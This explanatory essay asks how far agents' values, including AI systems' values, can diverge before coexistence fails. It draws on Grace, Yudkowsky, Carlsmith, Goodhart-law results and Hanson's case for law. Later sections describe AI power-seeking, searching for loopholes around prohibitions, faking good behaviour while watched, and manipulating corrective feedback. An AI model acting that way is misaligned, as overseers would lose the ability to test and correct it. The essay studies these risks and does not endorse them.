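# How much value divergence stable coexistence can tolerate

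## What it means for values to differ and for coexistence to be stable

Value divergence is the degree to which two agents rank outcomes differently. An agent here is anything that acts as though it prefers some outcomes to others, including people, animals, states and AI systems. No two agents who live side by side want exactly the same things, yet most get along. Political thinkers have long asked how far agents' values can differ before they stop getting along, and biologists and economists have their own versions of the question. It now matters for AI because some researchers hold that an AI system's alignment, the degree to which its aims match those of the people it affects, would have to be close to perfect for people to be safe. They argue that value may be fragile, in which case a small mismatch in aims would be about as bad as a large one.

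Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubted this and offered a useful way to picture the question. Each possible set of values is a point in a space, with similar values close together. Human values fill a region of this space, because people would probably still differ after long reflection, and even one person might reach different values depending on accidents of how they reflected. A larger region around it also includes agents whose values are not typically human but whose incentives reliably enough keep them from behaving badly. Grace's example is a particularly evil person who mostly does nothing very objectionable because it would not be in their interest.

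An AI trained on human goals will end up some distance from them, which Grace calls d. If d is small enough that the system stays inside the region of human values, a future it shapes should be no worse, in expectation, than one shaped by other people's values. Grace concedes that this could still be a large loss to you if you care much more about your own values than about other people's. A system somewhat farther out may still respond to incentives. Beyond that, neither protection applies. So a proof that perfect alignment is impossible would not prove that disaster will follow. Whether it does depends on how d compares with the sizes of the human region and the region where incentives work, which nobody knows.

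Grace names most of the complications. The region of values that incentives can keep in check is probably smaller for more capable agents. A system that only pretends to share its trainers' goals could have almost any values, so d might be enormous. The regions also need not be round, so the tolerable distance could be zero in some directions. This last point, which Grace makes in an endnote, limits the usefulness of any single number for d, because two systems equally far from us might pose completely different levels of danger. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) still thought current alignment techniques were probably insufficient to prevent a catastrophe, which in Grace's terms means they expected d to be too large or in a bad direction.

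Much of ordinary social life already depends on the outer region. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that people never shared a single utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes). Shared norms help keep the peace, but so do checks and balances, incentives and hard limits on what anyone can do, so most of us have never had to find out what our neighbours would do with unlimited power. Carlsmith does not offer this as reassurance about AI, which might upset those balances.

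### Values, beliefs, interests and behaviour

Other kinds of disagreement can look like value divergence. Two doctors who both want a patient to live may disagree about whether a drug will help, which is a question of fact that a good trial can settle. But if one doctor would give up a year of the patient's life to spare the patient pain and the other would not, they differ in values, and no trial can settle the disagreement.

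An agent's interests are what it stands to gain or lose in its actual situation. People's interests can clash even when their values look the same on paper. Carlsmith gives the example of two egoists, Bob and Sally, who each want good things for themselves. They might score identically on a questionnaire about general priorities, but if only one of them can have a particular house, they rank the outcomes in opposite order. Similar survey answers therefore don't show that two people will make good neighbours, and two people who both prize power may make very bad ones.

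Behaviour is different again, since values are only one of its causes. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave American adults a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and benevolence. Participants then chose among actions, each expressing one of those values, in more than a hundred dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The values people professed and those they acted on correlated at only 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For ten language models, the figure was 0.32. Some of the human gap may be noise, because participants gave the same answer only 69% of the time when a dilemma was repeated. Even so, people's professed values look like a weak guide to what they will do.

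People with opposed values can still behave compatibly, as they did in Voltaire's 1733 description of the Royal Exchange in London, in a letter excerpted by the National Constitution Center. Jews, Muslims and Christians did business there as though they all professed one religion, and called only bankrupts infidels. The Anglican relied on the Quaker's word. Presumably each trader still wanted his own faith to prevail, so their values on that subject remained opposed, as did many of their religious beliefs. But they all wanted partners who paid, and this shared interest was enough to make their behaviour compatible on the trading floor. Voltaire was writing polemic and surely simplified the scene, but the arrangement is familiar from any workplace.

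### What counts as stable coexistence

Coexistence is stable when no party destroys, expels or subjugates another, and when the arrangement recovers from small shocks. It can fail through violence, as when one side sets out to kill or cripple the other, or through separation, where both parties survive but one drives the other out or they divide the territory. It can also fail through domination, which is the easiest failure to miss because an occupied country may be quiet. Voltaire had domination and violence in mind when he wrote that a single permitted religion would probably make England's government arbitrary, while two would have people at each other's throats.

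The clause about shocks matters because every arrangement faces them. Suppose two villages share a well and a man from one of them steals from the other. The peace was stable if his village pays compensation and everyone keeps drawing water, but not if the theft starts a feud, even after years of calm.

Coexistence that can absorb shocks may still not last through a slow change in what the parties need from each other. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model human and AI populations that affect each other's growth. They ask separately whether AI behaviour that benefits people emerges, whether it persists, and whether there is enough of it for people to survive. In their model, such behaviour can emerge and persist without being enough for people to survive.

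Stable terms also don't have to be fair. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, explains why by distinguishing how well each party would do if the two had never met from the disagreement point, which is how well each would do if they have met and talks fail. A bargain has to beat only the disagreement point. Suppose the weaker party was living at a level of 100 before the stronger one arrived, and a conflict would reduce that by 40%. Its disagreement point is 60, so it will accept an offer of 70. The result can be peaceful, efficient and agreeable to both sides, yet leave the weaker party 30 worse off than if the stronger had stayed away. Mohseni does not claim that the earlier level is the right standard of fairness, and a person could reasonably demand more than 100 if the partnership produces a great deal. It is hard to say exactly where bad terms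 become domination, but a workable test is whether the weaker party keeps any real power to refuse.

### Measuring divergence as a distance

An obvious way to measure Grace's d is to score two agents on the same list of values, treat each set of scores as a point, and measure the distance between the points. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this, placing 106 language models and about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, in a space of ten values. People were on average 0.527 from the human mean. The proprietary models tabulated in the paper averaged 0.984 but varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, was at 0.608, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 1.505. A related measure compares whole distributions of answers instead of single points. On that measure, the two least similar national populations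 were 0.484 apart, and most models were farther than that from even the nearest country.

An AI system that lies farther from the human mean than the average person does can still be within the human region. Zhang and colleagues sort their respondents into five types, and the centre of the rarest, which holds about a tenth of humanity, is 0.691 from the mean. Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to the mean than that, while Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly farther away.

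Correlation, the measure Huang and colleagues used, gives the opposite result. It ignores how strongly an agent endorses values overall and compares which values it ranks above others. In the Reddit dilemmas, their ten models correlated at 0.99 with the average of 47 people, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. They attributed the apparent distance between models and people mainly to the models' higher scores across the board. Correlation is closer to value divergence as defined above, which concerns rankings. But intensity also matters, because two people with the same ranking may differ in whether they would fight for it.

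Agreement with an average also somewhat overstates how well the models match people's values. Averaging 47 people hides their disagreements, so a bland agent will resemble the average more than most of the 47 do, even though it can still be far from many of them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) supports this by showing that, even within the United States, people preferred AI responses that expressed widely different values, whereas all 21 leading models in the study leaned towards secular and self-expressive ones.

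### Measuring divergence as a chance of conflict

For a whole population, another approach is to pick two members at random and ask how likely they are to want incompatible things. If a group makes up a share p of a large population, the chance that both picks come from it is p × p. Add these squares over all groups and you have the chance that the two belong together; subtract from 1 and you have the chance that they do not:

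fractionalisation = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_G²)

where G is the number of groups. With ten equal groups each share is 0.1, each square is 0.01, the squares sum to 0.1, and fractionalisation is 0.9. Two equal groups score 0.5. A population split 90 to 10 scores only 0.18.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), presented at the AI conference AAAI, arrives at the same form by defining misalignment in a mixed population of people and AI systems as the probability that two randomly chosen agents hold incompatible goals. If G mutually exclusive goals are equally common, this probability approaches (G − 1)/G as the population grows, which is again 0.9 for ten goals. It is a little higher in small populations because no agent can be paired with itself. The exact value for n agents, derived in the paper's appendix, is n(G − 1) / (G(n − 1)), or about 0.95 for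 twenty agents with ten goals.

They also relax the assumption that goals either conflict completely or not at all. Each pair of goals gets a conflict score between 0 and 1, and each agent gets a weight for how important the issue is to it. One example involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. When the customer is ordering groceries, their aims nearly coincide and misalignment is 0.09. When the system is nudging the same customer towards clearance holiday items late at night, misalignment is 0.42. The weights and conflict scores are invented, so these figures aren't evidence about actual shops, but the example shows why it makes little sense to call two agents aligned without specifying the issue.

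The measure may predict trouble poorly. It gives ten equal groups a far higher score than two, but Voltaire worried about two, and a few large opposed camps (polarisation, in the technical sense) may be more dangerous than many small ones. Kierans and colleagues also acknowledge that their model describes a single moment and ignores power, so a population in which one agent could crush all the rest gets the same score as a population of equals.

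### How compatible goals come into conflict

Conflict scores depend on the available resources as well as on the goals. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. In principle both could be satisfied, since everything could be a red cube. But suppose there are 100 objects, and it takes one unit of energy to paint an object and one to cut it into a cube. With 200 units, both people get everything they want. With 120, painting every object leaves enough energy for only 20 cubes, so the two become rivals even though their values haven't changed. This rivalry depends on goals that can absorb any amount of resources. Someone who wanted only one red room and someone who wanted only one cubic table could coexist indefinitely.

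Scarcity need not lead to a fight, because the two could agree to share. The prisoner's dilemma shows why such agreements are hard to keep. Two players each choose whether to keep a deal or cheat. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other keeps the deal and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So both cheat, and each gets 1 point. Game theorists call this outcome an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice, even though both would have done better by keeping the deal.

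This can happen even if neither player wishes the other harm; indifference is enough. Suppose instead that each player counts the other's points as worth some fraction of their own. Keeping the deal with an honest partner is then worth 3 points plus that fraction of 3, while cheating is worth 5, so honesty is the better choice once the fraction exceeds two-thirds. Against a cheat, the fraction only has to exceed one quarter. The players can therefore value themselves well above each other and still cooperate. Even without any change in values, a penalty of more than 2 points for cheating makes honesty the better choice whatever the other player does, provided that somebody can enforce it against either of them.

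## Whether a slight difference in values is fatal when one agent faces no limits

A penalty for cheating restrains only an agent that somebody can punish. The case for near-perfect alignment assumes an agent so capable that nobody can punish it and its values alone determine what happens to everyone else. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI risk, argued that a future that did not inherit human morality in detail would contain "almost nothing of worth".

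Yudkowsky argued that good things exist because something that wants them works to bring them about, and that human values have many separate parts, some of them essential to all the rest. A mind with nearly the full set, lacking only our dislike of repetition, might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or falling in love without caring whether anything real lay behind the feeling, and so live in a permanent dream. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, leaving nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure that such a mind is possible. He conceded that some omissions would do less damage ("Not every single blow will shatter all value"), but he thought more than one would destroy everything of value.

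Even a very intelligent mind without boredom wouldn't notice anything missing, because nothing would be missing by its own standards. Competition wouldn't restore boredom either, because an efficient agent needs to explore only until it finds a good option, and after that it usually does better by repeating it. Yudkowsky regards the human craving for novelty as a quirk of how evolution built us. He doesn't need the future to look human and would welcome a galaxy of strange beings trading goods we can't imagine, but he fears that a future without our values would be dull.

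All these examples involve deleting something. Yudkowsky has also made a much stronger claim, that small distortions would be ruinous. Carlsmith quotes his remark that if you had an exact 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly. The examples of deletion don't support this stronger claim.

### Why extremes might matter

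The usual argument for the stronger claim is extremal Goodhart, the idea that two measures that agree in ordinary cases diverge when something pushes one of them to its extreme. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Citation counts, for instance, are a fair guide to good science as long as scientists aren't chasing citations.

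Suppose an AI's values resemble ours closely enough that we mostly like its favourites among the options anyone has considered so far. A very powerful optimiser searches a far larger set of options, including arrangements of matter nobody has thought of, and the resemblance may not hold there. If it fails completely, the AI's preference for an option is no evidence that the option is good for us. We should then expect its favourite to be about as good for us as a random arrangement of matter, which would almost certainly contain no people.

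This is Carlsmith's reconstruction, and he warns that a proper argument would have to explain when and why the resemblance breaks down. Nearly two years later, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he had still not seen anyone work out the argument rigorously.

### A theorem about leaving things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a rigorous result for one kind of error, an objective that omits something people care about. In its model, the world has several attributes, and people always want more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. People describe some of the attributes to a robot, which raises its score on those as far as it can.

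If the robot settles anywhere, it settles where every attribute omitted from its score is at its lowest possible level. While any omitted attribute is above that level, the robot can still raise its score by giving up a little of that attribute for more of one that counts.

That might be tolerable, but it becomes a disaster under two further conditions. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or worse than any given level. This roughly holds when each extra unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to what must be given up for it. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under both conditions, the robot will eventually push people's well-being below any given level, however terrible, regardless of which attributes people chose to mention or what method the robot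 uses.

One example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in its objective. Community well-being, in particular, is extremely hard to measure. Overall value rises at first and later falls below where it started, and the same happens whichever two values the designers include.

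### A worked example

Suppose an agent splits a budget of 10 between two goods, x and y, and the true value is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before, and value falls without limit as either good runs out, so people need some of both. The best split is 5 and 5, with a value of ln 25, or about 3.22.

An agent whose objective omits y moves the whole budget to x, and true value falls without limit. An agent that includes both goods but weights them wrongly, as 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y, spends 6 on x and 4 on y, which gives a true value of ln 24, or about 3.18. The table adds some errors between these two. Its last column shows how much of the budget a perfectly aligned agent could lose and still match each result.

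| Weight on x | Spending on x and y | True value | Budget wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 5 and 5 | 3.22 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 6 and 4 | 3.18 | 2% |
| 0.7 | 7 and 3 | 3.04 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 9 and 1 | 2.20 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 and 0.1 | −0.01 | 80% |
| 1 (y omitted) | 10 and 0 | no lower limit | 100% |

An agent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 wastes 2% of its resources no matter how many it has, so in this case a slight error isn't fatal even if the agent's power is unlimited.

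Grace objects to Yudkowsky that showing value can't survive the loss of a whole component is little evidence about what happens when components are slightly off. A face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace guesses that in 2009, writing values down seemed closer to the plan for building AI. A system that learns values from many examples should make errors more like the difference between 0.6 and 0.4 than like a missing component.

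Grace is right about the worked example, but small errors do little harm there because the agent's objective has the correct shape. Suppose the agent instead values the goods as 0.6x + 0.4y, so each extra unit of a good adds as much as the last. Its weights are no more wrong than before, and it ignores neither good. Yet every unit it moves from y to x raises its score by 0.2, so it moves them all, and true value again falls without limit. Weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999 would have the same result. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) credits Neth with suggesting that researchers study objectives of this type, which respond to everything people care about but are simpler than human values.

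An error in a function's shape is easy to miss. For amounts between 4 and 6, the straight line tangent to the natural logarithm at 5 is never off by more than 0.025. A system that had seen only those amounts could hardly tell the line from the curve, but at 0.001 the line is off by about 7.5.

Small errors in an agent's values are safe if they are small for every option. If the agent never misjudges an option's value by more than some amount e, its favourite can fall short of the true best by at most 2e, because it can overrate its favourite by e and underrate the best by e. An objective is dangerous when it is nearly right on the options anyone has checked but badly wrong on some that nobody has. Grace's example of generated faces doesn't settle which kind of objective AI systems will learn, because a face generator produces typical faces and nobody asks it for the most face-like image possible.

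Yudkowsky's emphasis has shifted this way. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he doubts that current methods are good enough to produce an AI that cares about love, novelty and honour but not music and freedom. On this view, the more likely failure is an AI whose goals look about right in training but whose ideal outcome outside training is far from what anyone hoped for.

Grace also couldn't think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) offers a candidate, valuing a means slightly for its own sake. Suppose an agent gets 100 points for reaching a goal, then has to wait about a thousand steps for another chance. An ideal agent averages about 0.1 points a step. Now add 5 points for every step spent at a halfway stage that is useful only as a route to the goal. The agent scores highest by staying there forever. The added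 5 points are only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, but the agent can collect them at every step, which is 50 times an ideal agent's average. The 2e rule still holds, but it doesn't rule out losing everything when e is larger than everything at stake.

### When pushing harder backfires

If a powerful agent's objective is badly wrong about some options, the chance that it chooses one of them depends largely on how often very large errors occur, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They treat the measure an agent optimises as the true goal plus an error, and examine what happens to the goal as the agent selects more strictly by the measure.

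When both the goal and the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, huge errors are extremely rare and stricter selection keeps improving the goal, though the measure very slowly becomes less informative among the top options. When errors follow a power law, huge ones are uncommon but far from negligible. If the goal has no such extremes, stricter selection helps at first and then hurts, until the agent does no better than picking at random. By then, a very high score mostly reflects a very large error. If the goal has more extreme highs than the errors, the measure remains excellent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a worst case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the goal falls without limit because the worst options have the most extreme errors.

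For cases where extreme errors are common, they offer a rule of thumb. If the measure and the goal correlate at 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. An agent that might pick one plan out of billions would need a still higher correlation.

In a simple simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm and scored them with a measure that underestimated how addicted users would become. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The best version scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the version that ranked first on the measure scored 986.

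That analysis mostly assumes that errors are unrelated to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. With normal distributions, the effect stayed benign as long as the goal varied more than the error. In an example with power-law errors, optimisation drove the goal to its minimum, and did so faster when extreme errors were rarer, so rarer extremes aren't always safer. Neither paper measured the errors in a real AI system's values, which you would need to know to apply these results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that extremes are common where an algorithm changes the people it serves, but they call part of this discussion speculative.

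In the model presented in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its objective contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. Yet for any amount of information, however small, some objective improves on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. On this account, the tolerable distance between an AI's values and ours shrinks as the AI becomes more capable.

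Restricting what an agent may change can also help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if their robot leaves every unmentioned attribute as it found it, then with a suitable objective all its gains are real. In the worked example, suppose people start with 3 of each good and 4 units to spare. An agent that gives y no weight but can't reduce it will raise x to 7. True value rises from ln 9 to ln 21, close to the best possible ln 25. But it is hard to tell a robot to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down. Their other remedy is for people to keep revising the objective so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond.

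### The same argument applied to people

The extremal Goodhart argument applies to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith points out that some humans hold values that Yudkowsky's examples present as ruinous. Several of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that had no connection to reality. By the standard of *Value is Fragile*, these friends would destroy nearly all value if they had unlimited power. In AI risk jargon, they are "paperclippers" relative to Yudkowsky, a term that comes from a hypothetical AI that turns the universe into paperclips.

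The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that run together for a stretch, where a passenger can board any of them, and then end on opposite sides of the map. Moral systems agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, because people designed them to fit the same everyday judgments. Followed far enough, they diverge. In Alexander's caricature, utilitarianism fills the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality has us all singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Carlsmith adds a less fanciful example. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a great deal in common with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. But with unlimited power, the first group would pursue bliss and the second might prefer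 an empty universe.

The argument also applies to your own future self. Your values may shift a little when you read a book or fall in love, so a strict enough believer in fragility should distrust even next year's self. Carlsmith doesn't accept this, and thinks a great many people would make a far better future than paperclips. If he is right, at least one premise needs qualifying. Perhaps people's values would converge if they reflected long enough, though Carlsmith calls that a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. Perhaps humans are similar enough to escape the problem and AI systems are not, since they probably differ from us much more than we differ from each other. Or small differences may do less damage than the argument suggests.

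Much of the problem is one of power. The test in the fragility argument is whether you would be happy with a universe that somebody had rearranged to suit their values alone. Most of your neighbours might fail that test, but they don't need to pass it to coexist with you as long as none of them has that kind of power.

It is less clear that dividing power would preserve the value of the future as a whole, and Carlsmith has yet to see a strong argument that it would. Suppose ten agents each control a tenth of the universe and optimise it to suit themselves. You keep a tenth if you are one of them, but if none of them shares your values, you may find all ten parts worthless. A balance of power protects those who hold some power, but it might not protect people who became too weak to bargain.

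The argument does not apply to all values. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering will find a universe of paperclips acceptable. An agent that cares even slightly about how things go by other agents' standards may also leave them well off. If the agent in the worked example puts 1% of its weight on y, it spends 0.1 on y from a budget of 10, but 100 from a budget of 10,000. This relies on diminishing returns, since an agent with a linear objective would still spend nothing on y. Carlsmith also has some sympathy with the worry that kindness might itself have to be almost exactly right if an agent pursued it hard enough.

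### Motives to refuse

Carlsmith, who wrote the 2025 essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, accepts for the sake of argument that an agent with slightly wrong long-term goals would ruin the future if it optimised for them hard enough. But Carlsmith replies that nobody needs to build such an agent, and that developers can instead aim for AI systems that follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

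A motive to refuse applies to the action an agent is considering now. An agent that won't lie rejects any option that involves lying, even if refusing now means telling five lies later, because it isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats in photographs, which a system can do reliably with a somewhat odd idea of what a cat is. The same idea would be far more likely to fail if the system had to produce the most cat-like image possible. Similarly, an AI might have learned a concept slightly different from honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". If the two concepts agree wherever the AI has a chance to do serious harm, it is as safe as an honest one.

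Almost any long-term goal gives an agent a reason to gain power, because power helps it reach the goal, but aiming to choose the most schmonest action available usually doesn't. A slightly wrong motive of the second kind may therefore cause strange behaviour without leading to a takeover.

Carlsmith concedes that the tolerance has limits. People will want AI systems that pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and every refusal then becomes an obstacle to the task. An agent that won't lie may look for a way to gain power that doesn't quite count as lying, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. This search brings back the pressure that the cat-recogniser avoided, because the agent is now looking for cases where its concept of lying differs from ours. Strengthening the prohibition only partly solves the problem. If the prohibition has too little weight, the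 goal overrides it, but if it has too much, the AI may become so obsessed with the faintest chance of breaking the rule that it is useless.

Testing may not reveal any of this. An AI could fake good behaviour while people are watching. Even a sincere AI's refusals in tests, where it can do no real damage, might not carry over to situations where it can, and alien motives would make this harder to predict.

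How flawed an agent's motive to refuse power can safely be therefore depends on the agent's options. If it has countless easy routes to power, a prohibition blocks only some of them. Carlsmith notes that on the classic argument, even an AI with ideal human virtues and perfect long-term goals would find a route its conscience allowed. If the routes are few and risky, a moderate aversion may be enough. Carlsmith is more hopeful about AI systems of intermediate ability, because people can still restrict their options. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems to turn down power over us if they have strange drives.

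## Whether law and institutions can stand in for shared values

Law already helps keep the peace between people who want different things. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson argued that it would also matter more than values for getting along with intelligent machines. When he asked a class of undergraduates what sort of future robots they would want, most wanted weak ones that would stay below people in status. Two dozen experts at a workshop were mostly willing to accept powerful robots, but insisted that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had overlooked the importance of law.

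Hanson would judge robots as you might judge a new country if you had to leave your own. You would probably want people you already knew and liked, a demand for your skills, cheap goods and little risk of robbery or murder. You probably wouldn't look for a nation of sickly, stupid people, or study how its residents answer the World Values Survey. Once robots became vastly more capable than people, we would be like someone choosing a country to retire in, with little to sell but savings to protect. If the robots respected our property, Hanson expected us to live comfortably, though no longer at the centre of things.

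Hanson allowed that values would matter somewhat, since newcomers might vote to overturn the laws you depend on, or revolt if they were unhappy enough. But if they get what they want mainly through trade, you needn't care much what they want.

### Hanson against Chalmers

The philosopher David Chalmers wrote that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster by human standards. If it valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, he argued, we couldn't expect to survive in the long run. Hanson replied in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that Chalmers had given no reason to fear robots beyond the usual reasons for fearing foreigners.

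Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people who looked, talked and acted like them, so they were probably wise to fear strangers and kill unexpected ones on sight. People have since developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which need much less similarity. Hanson thinks these require only that each side know what behaviour to expect from the other and speak a language the other can translate.

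People also fear that richer newcomers will outbid them. Most goods don't become scarcer when other people get rich, but the number of houses with a sea view is limited. Your descendants are more likely to lose theirs to newcomers who love sea views as you do than to newcomers who prefer mountains, so similar values create rivalry here, as they did for Bob and Sally. Hanson thought modest savings would be enough for your descendants to survive if property rights stayed secure.

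That leaves war and theft, which Hanson took more seriously. Nations have greatly reduced both over the last few centuries, and Hanson gives little of the credit to empathy and most of it to better ways of making commitments and monitoring each other. The trend may not continue, but the mere possibility that a foreign power will attack one day is a poor reason to exterminate it now, especially since we seem to gain when distant foreigners get rich.

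In a later addendum, Hanson agreed that robots' values make some difference and that we have things to fear from them, but thought it a mistake to dwell on how much their values differ from ours overall. Hanson recommended living intermingled with robots, so that many natural alliances include members of both groups, and using the same institutions within each group as between them. The reasoning seems to be that a robot that wants its own property safe from other robots has a reason to defend a law that also protects humans' property. If a separate law covered dealings with humans, robots could drop it and lose little.

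The cryptographer Wei Dai doubted that either recommendation would work. Dai thought AI systems would probably live apart from us, because the environment that suits them best is likely to be very different from ours. They might also cooperate in ways suited to their own minds, which people would find very difficult to join. Hanson answered that, historically, law, trade and treaties have kept the peace with powerful foreigners far better than attempts to change their values. One reader pointed out that this comparison isn't quite fair, because foreigners already have values and defend them, whereas parents have some success in passing values to their children. Developers, too, have more influence over a new AI system than over a foreign state. Hanson also assumes that law would bind a party far stronger than the people it protects.

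### Holding together without agreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, apply a similar view to whole societies. Most of them work at Google DeepMind but speak only for themselves. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. They find it, for example, in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to give an AI the wishes people would have if they knew more and thought faster.

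Leibo and colleagues call convergence an axiom by analogy with geometry, where dropping the usual assumption about parallel lines gives a different but consistent system. They think a theory of AI safety can likewise work without assuming convergence. They borrow Scott Alexander's distinction between people who think their opponents are mistaken and people who think their opponents want something different. They side with the second group, because many disagreements have persisted despite more education, information and time to think.

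On their account, a society is held together by practical arrangements, which they compare to the stitches in a patchwork quilt. Traffic laws let strangers with different destinations share a road. Legislators who disagree about almost everything still follow the rules of debate. People comply for many reasons besides agreement. They may accept a judge's ruling against them because they think the procedure was fair, or obey a law they hate because the state will enforce it, as the US government did with school desegregation. Others profit from the system or are used to it.

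This is a fair description of many peaceful societies, but some of them would fail the test of coexistence used here. Leibo and colleagues count a system as stable even when powerful groups uphold it for their own benefit and others resent it, which may be domination. Their case also combines the claim that people go on disagreeing with the claim that institutions could keep the peace however deep the disagreement went. The first is easy to show, but it doesn't establish the second. Leibo and colleagues themselves say that peace among people with different values often relies on widely held procedural norms and on shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes.

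They propose four principles for designing AI:

- **Contextual grounding.** A system should know enough about its situation to behave suitably. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from technical support.
- **Community customisation.** Communities should be able to shape the norms of the AI they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- **Continual adaptation.** Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval after their release, because norms change.
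- **Polycentric governance.** Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over what counts as appropriate, so that no single body decides.

The principle of shared authority matters most for safety. Leibo and colleagues assume that some misalignment will always remain, and they think the main danger is that one agent or close coalition will gain overwhelming power. In Grace's terms, they would rather enlarge the region where incentives work than try to bring d close to zero. They recognise that a powerful AI might manipulate the feedback meant to correct it, so they propose designing feedback that gets stronger when somebody tries to manipulate it. Such feedback would be excellent, but they don't explain how to design it.

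### How a group settles what is acceptable

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, argues in *Alignment is social* (2025) that human groups work by coordinating on judgments about which behaviour is acceptable, without first giving everyone the same preferences. If a co-worker leaves the milk out, people in the office talk about whether that is all right, and a rule emerges. Small bands of hunter-gatherers settled such questions around the fire. As groups grew and became more diverse, they needed elders, and later courts and legislatures, to decide unclear cases. In this sense, a person is aligned if their conduct fits the group's judgments, whatever they would privately like to do.

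Law and institutions can stand in for shared values even if everybody is selfish, according to Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An institution labels certain acts as punishable. Members of the group, not just the victims, then punish offenders by mocking them or refusing to do business with them. Selfish members avoid the labelled acts because they can predict the punishment. Everyone needs to use the same labels so that they punish the same acts, so an institution is more likely to succeed if its rulings are clear, stable, general and neutral. Once people support an institution in this way, it can also change the labels without destroying the order, as legislatures did when they began to require seat belts.

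Refusing to deal with known cheats deters cheating only if enough people do it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, honesty is the better choice if cheating carries a penalty of more than 2 points. If a known cheat has ten neighbours and each refuses a deal that would have been worth 0.3 points to the cheat, the penalty is 3 points, which is enough. If only six refuse, the penalty falls to 1.8 points, and cheating an honest partner is again the better choice.

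Hadfield and colleagues worry that AI agents could cause such a shortfall. If four of the ten neighbours hand their purchasing to software that selects only on price and quality, the cheat goes unpunished, although nobody's values have changed. They therefore want AI agents to help enforce a community's norms, for example by refusing to deal with firms that break the law.

An AI agent would first have to know what the norms are. Its instructions can't cover every situation, and people in the same position fill the gaps by asking what their community would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that building a machine to do this is a different research programme from teaching it people's preferences. Groups enforce arbitrary rules about dress and greetings alongside useful ones, so an outsider can't work out the rules from what would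 benefit everyone and has to watch what gets punished. Hadfield calls the ability to do this normative competence.

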